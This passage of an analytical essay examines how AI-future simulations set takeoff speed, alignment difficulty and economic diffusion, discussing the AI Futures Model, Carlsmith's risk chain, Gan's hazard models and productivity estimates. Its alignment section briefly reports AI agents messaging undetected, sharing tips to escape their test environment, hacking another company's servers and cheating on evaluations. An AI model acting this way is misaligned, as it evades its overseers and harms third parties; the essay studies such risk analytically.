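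Small differences around 1 matter enormously. Say the first doubling takes six months (an invented figure) and r stays constant:

| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

The first two doublings take about 13 months in the 0.8 world and about 11 in the 1.2 world. With noisy measurements, an observer at that point could hardly tell which world they were in, although the thousandfold improvement comes nine years later in the 0.8 world.

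If r stays above 1, the equation gives infinite progress in a finite time. Software can't improve forever, so r has to fall at some point, and a modeller also has to assume how much improvement is possible.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r mainly from past algorithmic progress, measured by how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. They then raised the estimate because better algorithms also make new abilities possible at the same level of compute. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the historical evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, i.e. that r could be above 1. Published rates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to support a much stronger conclusion. The past is also an imperfect guide because developers had more chips to experiment with almost every year,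 whereas in a pure software explosion the supply of chips would stay fixed.

AI 2027's takeoff forecast used a similar parameter, r, with a weaker basis. It derived r from a guess about how long human researchers alone would take to get from one milestone to the next. With that value, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Because r was calibrated to a judgement, the forecast acceleration was only as reliable as that judgement.

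### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project's later model, from December 2025, splits the process into three stages, with the same equations running through all of them.

**Automating coding.** The first parameter to set is the effective compute at which an Automated Coder becomes possible. The original version's estimate used an extension of METR's time horizon trend and a guess at what horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder. The model then calculates when the leading company will have that much effective compute, accounting for changes in the growth of its compute and workforce and for the help it already gets from AI.

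In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set this level. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the project prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the project extrapolates the uplift minus 1. In a simple version, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the excess over 1 at 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

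The present uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study. METR considered the study's results too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would require 8.9 doublings and move the date to spring 2030.

The estimate of the doubling time is even less reliable. Surveys of Anthropic's staff showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. But the earlier figure is the median answer of people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so the two aren't really comparable. The estimate was lengthened to about 3.5 months because the newer AI model was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

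All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. I would give this agreement little weight.

**Automating research taste.**

 This stage runs from the Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Two parameters do most of the work. One is how much more value the best researcher gets from each experiment than the median researcher does. The other, the taste slope, is how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. In August the three forecasters used these medians:

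| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best researcher relative to median | 4 | 4 (previously 3.7) | 4.35 |
| Taste slope, on the model's own scale | 3 | 2.3 (previously 2.1) | 2.69 |

After full automation, human researchers no longer contribute anything, and the model simulates AI improving itself towards an assumed upper limit. The main milestones are TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

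Whether progress accelerates depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median parameters from December 2025, taste improves slightly too slowly. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, which is loosely comparable to an r of 0.8. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Growing compute and better coding also help, so a takeoff can still be quick even if taste alone doesn't make progress accelerate.

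The inputs differ a lot in how much evidence supports them:

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Present time horizon and its doubling time | METR's measurements |
| Present coding uplift and its growth | Staff surveys, one METR study and judgement |
| Growth of compute and workforce | Projections from December 2025 |
| Horizon or revenue of an Automated Coder | Intuitive guess |
| Taste slope | How fast AI crossed the human range on other measures, plus judgement |

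The evidence is therefore strongest for the first stage and weakest for the later stages, which determine the speed of takeoff. Kokotajlo said in December that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He also thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values, and he expected little such evidence within a year.

### What the 2026 revisions changed

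The April revision mostly changed dates. As Kokotajlo reported, the forecasters' medians for TED-AI and the Automated Coder both moved about a year and a half earlier. The time between the two milestones therefore hardly changed.

Before the August revision, the model let a developer benefit from better algorithms without first training a new AI system with them. The AI Futures Project now simulates those training runs, which slows takeoff somewhat and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland's higher values for research taste have the opposite effect. He raised them because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

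The forecasts now explicitly assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed AI down would not prove them wrong.

The agreement between the three ways of dating the Automated Coder is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the same people chose the parameters for each. They acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

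Lifland's December parameters gave a 26% chance that takeoff, from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, would happen within one year and a 43% chance that it would happen within three, so the model's median was over three years. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland's own forecast was 30% within one year and 60% within three, which puts his median between one and three years.

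A worked example that the project published in 2026 uses a shorter span of 18 months from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) borrows this figure for an economic model of racing AI companies. He labels it a judgement, so readers can see that it is not a new estimate, and he repeats his main results with takeoffs of 9 to 36 months.

Modellers also disagree about whether early takeoffs tend to be fast. In the December model, they do. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened more sharply than AI 2027's, compared with 17% of all simulations. One reason is that some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. Davidson's lower training requirement likewise made takeoff earlier and faster.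 Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was right. He suggested that if full automation comes late, developers will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. A modeller who accepts his argument would have to weaken the correlation or reverse it, and no data yet show which is correct.

### The case for slower values

**A shortage of compute for experiments can limit the speed of takeoff.** A million automated researchers can propose many ideas, but they have to test them on the same hardware. The AI Futures Model includes this limit, so further gains in coding matter less as compute for experiments becomes scarce. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are a bottleneck but identify possible workarounds. Lifland expects that developers with abundant AI labour would shift to research that needs less compute. Better research taste would also help, because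 researchers would learn more from each experiment. A fast takeoff is therefore still possible despite this limit, but none of these replies measures how much the limit would slow it.

Training a new AI system from scratch takes months. In the example with an r of 2, the tenth doubling would take about eight days, and a developer couldn't retrain its AI from scratch that often. It could still make rapid progress by combining several improvements in one training run or updating an existing system, but the delay makes takeoffs of a few weeks or months harder to believe. The August revision moved the AI Futures Model toward slower takeoffs.

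**Data may run short.** Davidson's model leaves out data, and the AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen his timelines a bit, at least if developers can't fully rely on AI-generated data. Kokotajlo considers data efficiency one of the more plausible limits of current AI, but thinks that learning from many deployed agents might make up for poor efficiency. Both positions are guesses, so modellers have little evidence for choosing a value.

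**Growth in compute may slow.** Developers can't keep raising their spending at the present rate, new chip factories take years to build, and chips may approach physical limits. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes such a slowdown. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its yearly growth then falls gradually from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Most of the 40 trajectories METR plotted still reach 99% automation of AI research by the early to mid-2030s. The slowdown starts only about two years before the central date of about 2032, so it has little time to affect the result. It would affect a takeoff that began in the 2040s much more.

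Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Halving the share of compute that goes to research extends the 18 months to just 22.1, because the developer's total compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing on the first day of takeoff, the same equations would give about 32 months. Both delays depend on Gan's assumed returns to compute, and higher returns would make them longer.

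The main reply about hardware is that AI could speed up chip design and production as well. The AI Futures Model leaves this out, and Halstead thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even if software progress stalls, feedback through better chips, or through the whole chain of production, could still lead to very fast growth. But they expect those loops to start more gradually, so their argument is stronger evidence against a takeoff lasting decades than for one lasting months.

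## Setting the difficulty of alignment

Modellers have no agreed unit for alignment difficulty, whereas they can state takeoff speed in years. Someone who calls alignment hard may mean that it will take decades of research, that safe AI will always be much less useful than unsafe AI, or that nobody will ever manage it. AI 2027 implicitly measures difficulty in months of delay, since its better ending depends on a few months being enough. Other simulations use a probability of catastrophe, a rate at which research lowers the danger, a named difficulty level or a person's ruling, and there is no fixed way to convert between these measures.

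The probability of an AI takeover is also hard to measure. No AI has ever taken power from humanity, so there are no past cases to count, and it is unclear exactly when a takeover has happened. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post on ways to slow AI development, lists possible markers of an irreversible takeover. An early one is that a chief executive can no longer switch off her own data centre, and a late one is that more than a billion people are dead. Two forecasters who expect the same events could report different probabilities because they picked different markers.

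### Multiplying six probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into a chain of six premises. The last column raises the first five by ten points each:

| Premise | Carlsmith's value | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 75% |
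| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does so but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% |
| Some deployed AI seeks power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
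| **Product** | **5%** | **12%** |

No single change in the last column would look like a serious disagreement, but together the changes more than double the result. Lowering the probability of each of the same five premises by ten percentage points gives 1.8%.

Of Carlsmith's premises, the one about how hard it is to avoid power-seeking comes closest to alignment difficulty. Doubling its probability from 40% to 80% doubles the product of all the premises to about 10%. But someone who thinks alignment is that hard would probably also expect more failures after deployment and less success in containing them. If they put those two premises at 85% and 60%, the product is 20%. A slider for a single premise would therefore understate how much their view differs from Carlsmith's.

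That premise is also a comparison, because it is true only if safe AI is much harder to build than AI that merely looks good enough to deploy. It could be false even if safe AI were very hard to build, for instance if unsafe AI misbehaved so obviously that nobody wanted it.

A chain with more steps tends to give a lower probability. Six steps that each look 90% likely multiply to 53%, and forecasters who are reluctant to write 99% will lower the result further without noticing. Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, so the total risk from AI could be higher than its product.

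In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new values for the premises. Certainty about the first two, with the other four unchanged, would raise the product only to 9.9%. So if he was still multiplying probabilities for the same six premises, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later ones, though a reader can't tell whether it was the one about alignment.

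### A hazard that research can lower

Carlsmith's chain has no input for effort, so a government that wants to know how much another year of safety research would help has to guess a new set of probabilities. The economist Li Gan includes effort in the equations of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer.

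The model works with a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% means H = 1.39, and 40% means H = 0.51.

In any month, the hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

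F is capability, on a scale from 0 (the Automated Coder) to 1 (TED-AI, the top-expert milestone). The term h(F) is what Gan calls state hazard, the danger of running a system of that capability. The term k(F) × speed is step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves the hazard. The safety yield is the amount that a month of research adds to S when safety gets its usual 5% of compute.

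Alignment difficulty includes both how dangerous AI systems are before any safety work and how much that work reduces the danger. The effectiveness of safety work can determine whether slowing down helps at all. A slower company runs each dangerous system for more months, which raises the total state hazard, but its researchers also have more time. In one of Gan's comparisons, a limit on capability research lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research has no effect, that limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

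In the model, delay can increase risk when research is useless, but a 12-month pause at the very start still lowers it by 4.7 percentage points. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company afterwards moves faster through the later, more dangerous stages and spends less time in them. This result depends on the assumption that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If hazard rose more steeply, the pause could increase risk.

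### Where the hazard numbers come from

Nobody has measured the yield of safety research in units of hazard, as Gan acknowledges. He works it out from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's August post. The post says that its writers are "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty" and gives the figures "for the sake of example", as the conclusions of imaginary risk assessors. Gan's main inputs have these origins:

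| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability if government caps each company's risk | about 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| What the cap amounts to | a 12-month pause at the start, with compute standing still | Gan's assumption |
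| Danger in the upper half of the capability scale | three quarters of the total | Gan's assumption |
| Division between state and step hazard | half each | Gan's assumption |
| Safety yield | 0.0861 a month | fitted to the 40% |

A year of research at yield σ multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12σ). Reducing H from 1.39 to 0.51 requires a factor of about 0.37, so σ is about 0.083. Gan's exact fitted value is slightly higher because he also counts the small hazard during the pause. At his value, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

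The same rough calculation gives very different yields for other guesses about the capped risk:

| Probability with the cap | Cumulative hazard | Monthly yield | Research needed to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.152 | 5 months |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.083 | 8 months |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.035 | 20 months |

If the AI Futures Project had written 60% instead of 40%, safety research would be less than half as productive in Gan's model. The post offers its figure as an illustration, so it gives no evidence for preferring either number.

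Treating a risk cap as a pause at the start is also debatable. The AI Futures Project likes risk caps largely because they would slow development late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest and capable AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, a month of research produces the same amount of knowledge whenever it happens. If a large part of the reduction to 40% was supposed to come from better research late in takeoff, his fit overestimates the effect of early research.

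### What a different guess would change

Gan uses the yield to ask whether a regulator can promise both that the combined hazard from three companies will stay at or below 4.92% a month and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay is meant to keep a foreign rival from catching up.

Without any safety knowledge, running the final system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1; at 2.82 a month, catastrophe would probably come within days or weeks.) Research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted yield, and the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 months of a normal takeoff plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than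 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value, the company cannot keep both promises under any rule.

This minimum is optimistic because it leaves no compute for building the final system. One plan that would work needs 0.69 of the fitted productivity. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs a smaller share of it and safety research gets the rest. At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan's bounds don't show whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

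The 60% guess gives a yield about 0.4 times the fitted one. That is well below 0.57, so if the hazards and the ceiling stay the same, the two promises cannot both be kept. One number that forecasters made up for an example can therefore change the answer to the paper's main question.

Others put the risk at full speed far below 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so they can't simply replace the 75%. In his paper on racing companies, Gan calls 75% the upper end of a range and repeats his main results at 25%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and coordinated companies when the full-speed risk is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%.

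Switching to the 25% case tests only one of the two parts of alignment difficulty, because it makes AI less dangerous without making safety research any less productive. Gan also lowers the capped risk from 40% to 10%, so that the cap removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard and the yield stays the same. Someone pessimistic about safety research could accept the 25% but think the 10% is too low. If the cap lowered the risk only to 15%, the yield would be about 0.048 by the same rough method.

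The racing model also can't be fitted to some of the risk estimates. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and chooses the strength of commercial competition that would make them do so. No strength works if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, as it is in the medians from the surveys of researchers. At such low risk, companies would race harder than he assumes even with no prize to win, because they are impatient and each counts only its own share of the added risk. The fit also fails if the capped risk is above about 49%, which rules out the 60% guess.

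*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reuses the 75%, the 40% and the fitted yield in a model of two rival countries. It assumes that the trailing country gets half the leader's safety yield. Similar risk figures in all three papers therefore count as one judgement, which came from the same blog post.

Gan writes that his numbers show what the example's judgements imply and "are not estimates". He also lists limits unrelated to the example, including the assumptions that compute grows at the same pace whatever the rules, that inspectors can observe the hazard, and that a company held to a small research share doesn't invest to regain its speed. His algebraic results hold without the example, so a reader who rejects the 75% can still use the method with other values.

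### Letting the player choose

Games often let the player choose how difficult alignment is, as they would any other difficulty level. Jack Stennett introduced his browser game, the *AI Governance Strategy Game*, in *AI Governance Strategy Builder*. The player directs the world's response to an AI race and starts by answering the question "which world are we in?" The player then chooses how many resources world leaders have committed, a broad strategy, institutions, laws and technical controls. The program runs a Monte Carlo simulation that combines these choices with the chosen world, chance, and bonuses or penalties for institutions that help or hinder each other.

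The worlds are named after well-known people. They include a LeCun mode, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of AI takeover are misplaced, and a Yudkowsky mode, after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. These names are easy to remember, but each covers several opinions at once. A person can agree with Yudkowsky that alignment is very hard but disagree with him about how well governments would cooperate, and a single level cannot represent that combination.

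In Yudkowsky mode, Stennett's demonstration policies succeeded 0% of the time. That could mean the policies were poor or that nobody can win at that level. Players can find out by trying other policies or by reading the code, which Stennett has published. One commenter noticed that the choice of resources works as a second difficulty setting, although the game presented it as part of normal play, and Stennett then made this clearer. He also warns that the game doesn't really capture what makes AI governance hard.

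Stennett suggests that players choose the world they believe in and the policies that go with it, such as a global moratorium in Yudkowsky mode or laissez-faire in LeCun mode. The results then mostly reflect the players' own assumptions. Players would learn more by trying the same policies at every difficulty level and looking for ones that do tolerably well at all of them. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* is closer to this approach, treating alignment difficulty and timelines as open questions and asking policymakers to adapt as evidence comes in.

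Levels tell the user more when their descriptions say what would have to be true. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the spectrum from very easy to impossible into three cases. These translate fairly well into the two parts of Gan's model, although the translation is not Anthropic's:

| Case | What Anthropic supposes | Danger without new safety work | Yield of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
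| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient | Very low | Hardly matters |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial effort can prevent it | Considerable | High enough to succeed in time |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | High | Close to zero |

The existing methods include training AI on human ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which trains it to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic subdivides the intermediate case by method. In a medium-easy world, developers can make a lot of progress by refining techniques like Constitutional AI. In a medium-hard one, the best hope may be mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Dividing the case by method at least lets researchers check whether a given method works on a given system, which they cannot do when a level is identified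 only by a person's name.

The three cases also call for different actions. In the pessimistic one, Anthropic wants to gather evidence that safety methods cannot work and to raise the alarm, because nobody should build very advanced AI. Near that end of the range, more safety research achieves nothing and only stopping development helps. A simulation with a single slider from easy to hard would hide this, because it would imply that more difficulty always calls for more research.

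### Letting a referee decide

Some simulations have no setting for alignment difficulty, because a person decides during play whether an AI turns out to be safe. Intelligence Rising is a workshop game in which teams play governments and AI companies in a race towards transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Human facilitators run the game and judge what the teams' actions lead to. Where the outcome of a risky deployment depends on judgement, that outcome reflects the facilitators' and designers' views about alignment.

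A human referee can take account of events that no formula covers, such as a team sharing its safety research with a rival or ignoring a warning. But her view of alignment difficulty influences every game without being recorded as a number. If players who race usually lose control of their AI, the result may reflect the dynamics of racing or only her belief that hurried safety work fails.

Organisers can expose the assumption about alignment with little extra work. Before announcing an outcome, the referee writes down the probability that the AI is safe, then rolls dice to decide whether it is. Other referees can later use the written record to estimate the probability for the same final position. If one says 20% and another says 80%, the organisers know that the ending can depend on the referee's view of alignment.

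When language models are the players, a language model can also be the referee. Repeating the game many times doesn't make the referee's rulings more accurate. Suppose a model rules that the AI is unsafe in 700 of 1,000 games. The statistical error is only about three percentage points either way, but it covers only random variation between games. Another model, or the same model with a differently worded instruction, might give 30%, so the 1,000 rulings amount to a single estimate of alignment difficulty.

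The AI Futures Project has proposed using referees in the real world. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each AI company's operations over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates in a weighted average, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay under a limit such as 1% a month. This would at least produce numbers that people could compare and criticise. But METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no such numbers, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe.

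When assessors disagree, the choice of average can determine whether a company passes. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, and only the first two estimates are under the limit, the company fails on the equally weighted average of nearly 1.9% but would pass on the median of 0.5%.

### Whether one number is enough

The two parts of Gan's model show that a single probability of catastrophe omits how quickly research reduces the risk. A 75% risk that falls quickly with research calls for the opposite policy from one that never falls. Using a single value for the yield has a similar weakness, because nobody knows the true value.

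Take two versions of Gan's fit, again ignoring the hazard during a pause. In one, the yield is certainly 0.083. In the other, alignment is either fairly easy, with a yield of 0.152, or hard, with a yield of 0.035, and the odds are even. Both give a 75% risk at full speed and 40% after a year of extra research, so they match the AI Futures Project's example equally well. They disagree about longer pauses:

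| Extra research before takeoff | Risk with one certain yield | Risk with even odds of easy and hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 40% | 40% |
| 24 months | 17% | 24% |
| 36 months | 7% | 17% |

After three years, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the hard world, where the risk is still 33%. A modeller who enters only her best guess for the yield leaves out that world, so her simulation makes long pauses look safer than her beliefs imply. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws the yield from a range avoids this mistake.

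Difficulty can also change with capability. Stronger AI might help with safety research, which would raise the yield during takeoff. Methods that work on one system might also fail on the next, so that old knowledge loses its value. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves the compute for capability research into safety:

| Yield by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start the pause | Fall in probability of catastrophe |
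|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 48 points |

In the first three rows, pausing immediately is the best option or nearly so. When both changes happen together, waiting nine months is better, but only by about 3 points. The share of knowledge that survives matters much more for the size of the benefit. If half of it fades over the takeoff, the plan that needed 0.69 of the fitted productivity needs more than the full amount. A simulation that includes safety research should therefore have a separate parameter for how well today's methods carry over to stronger systems.

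The difficulty of alignment also depends on what developers build. The AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, and to avoid systems that reason at length in ways humans can't read. Such choices could lower the danger before anyone makes a new discovery, but a simulation with a fixed difficulty setting can't represent that effect.

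An adequate description of alignment difficulty needs to specify at least how dangerous AI would be if nobody did more safety work, how much that work would achieve, and what share of its results would still hold as AI gets stronger. The first two may be enough for a short simulation of a single generation of AI. A single number is tolerable when the user only wants to compare a few fixed worlds and the assumptions behind each level are stated plainly.

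### What current models can tell a modeller

There is plenty of evidence that today's AI systems misbehave, which counts against the most optimistic settings, in which existing methods already work well enough. According to Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI safety…right?* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had messaged each other undetected for months, shared tips for breaking out of their test environment and hacked another company's servers. METR also had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because it often cheated on its tasks.

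Lists of incidents are less useful for choosing a number. They give no rate, because nobody knows how many chances to misbehave the agents passed up, and they provide little evidence about what research could do. To narrow the range for the yield, researchers would have to measure how often a system misbehaves before and after they apply a safety method. They would also have to apply the same method to the next, stronger system to learn how well knowledge carries over.

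Suppose a method halves the rate of cheating in this year's system but cuts it by only 29% in next year's. On Gan's logarithmic scale, the method has kept half of its protective effect. The calculation assumes that cheating is a stand-in for catastrophic behaviour, which may be wrong. But it would replace a pure guess with one based on some data, and Gan argues that this kind of measurement would make a regulator's promises practical to keep.

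Regular drills in shutting down advanced AI systems would also help a modeller estimate the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, that people would fail to stop AI that had started to seek power. Successful drills with present systems would lower that probability somewhat, and failed drills should raise it a good deal. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety and governance at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Mother Jones that nobody outside the AI companies knows of anything like a fire drill for shutting down their most advanced systems.

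People who accept all of this evidence still disagree about later systems. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic worlds might look optimistic until very powerful AI exists, because some problems may appear only once AI can understand its own situation and deceive people. It compares people judging such an AI to a chess novice who struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. But Anthropic also favors experiments, arguing that researchers who rely on theory alone may fixate on problems that never arise and miss ones that do. It wants to study the most advanced systems available because they most resemble the ones it worries about.

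The disagreement comes down to how differently present systems would behave in easy and hard worlds. Say a modeller starts with even odds between the two. If she thinks a current system would pass a safety test 90% of the time in an easy world and 80% of the time in a hard one, a pass raises her probability of the easy world only from 50% to 53%. If she thinks hard worlds would already show themselves, with a pass rate of 30%, the same result raises it to 75%. (All these figures are invented.)

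With the first pair of figures, a failed test changes her estimate more than a pass does, lowering her probability of the easy world to 33%. Someone who expects deception to appear late can therefore consistently take today's misconduct seriously while giving little credit for good behaviour. An optimist can reply that visible misconduct is the kind developers are best able to fix, and that a failure in a loosely supervised test is weak evidence about a system they have had time to correct. Results from a single generation of systems can't settle the matter. It would help more if researchers repeatedly used results from one generation to forecast how the next will behave under the same safety methods, then published how far off they were.

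## Setting the pace of economic diffusion

Economic diffusion is easier to measure than alignment difficulty, because many firms already use AI and statistical agencies survey them about it. A modeller needs three separate numbers: how many tasks AI can do, how much of that work firms give it, and how much this raises their output. Suppose AI could prepare 80% of an accountancy firm's tax returns. The firm might use it for only 20%, because most clients still send paper records, and might finish only 3% more returns, because a partner has to check and sign every one. A modeller who used 80% for all three numbers would greatly overstate the increase in the firm's output.

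### One formula, very different answers

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated it in 2024 and published it in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's share of output. His calculation was

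4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The 4.6% is the share of the economy's tasks, by value, that AI will affect within ten years, and the 14.4% is the average cost saving on those tasks. The result is the rise in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over the whole decade, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71% and warned that even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

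Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different readings of the literature into the same formula and got about ten times as much:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using it pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
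| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **9.7** |

(The first column multiplies to the earlier draft's result. Acemoglu's later 14.4% implies a labour share of about 53%.)

The largest difference is in what AI can do. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires, while studies of individual tasks found a bit under 20%. The 60% is also a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

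The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost for only that share of the vision tasks it could do in American firms. Aghion and Bunel object that using this figure holds the cost of AI constant for a decade. Over ten years, the share would rise to about 50% if the cost fell by 22% a year, and to about 80% if it fell by 50% a year. The 23% is therefore partly an assumption about diffusion, although it is not labeled as one in the formula.

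Estimates of the saving in labour costs depend on which experiments an economist accepts. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service workers. Aghion and Bunel use 25% for customer service, because the gain grew after the first month, and add a study of programmers that found 56%. Acemoglu had left that study out because its task was too narrow. If a worker produces 40% more per hour, the labour cost per unit falls by only 29%, so entering 40% as the saving overstates the effect wherever a study measured output per hour.

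Aghion and Bunel's full range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The low end is almost the same as Acemoglu's estimate, so the two sides mostly disagree about which studies to trust. Aghion and Bunel also checked their range against earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year when electricity spread through European industry, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the late 1990s.

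Critics who arrive at higher totals than Acemoglu still don't agree on which of his inputs is too low. *AI Economics* (2026) puts his figures and a larger estimate from Anthropic into one formula and finds that the whole gap comes from the productivity gain per task, since the two use nearly the same share of tasks. Aghion and Bunel, however, got most of their increase from a larger share of tasks.

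A table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of the cumulative gain as 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055. The same table lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, but their paper gives 0.68. A modeller who copied that row would start from at most about 59% of the paper's figure.

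The formula also omits some effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu dismisses two of them without good evidence: AI could improve work that machines already do, and it could create new tasks. Jones and Tonetti, who study the history of automation, give a reason to take the first complaint seriously. If a firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. A cost saving measured soon after adoption may therefore miss most of the eventual benefit. Because that improvement takes time, the objection is stronger for a 2050 forecast than for a 2034 one.

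### How GATE turns investment into growth

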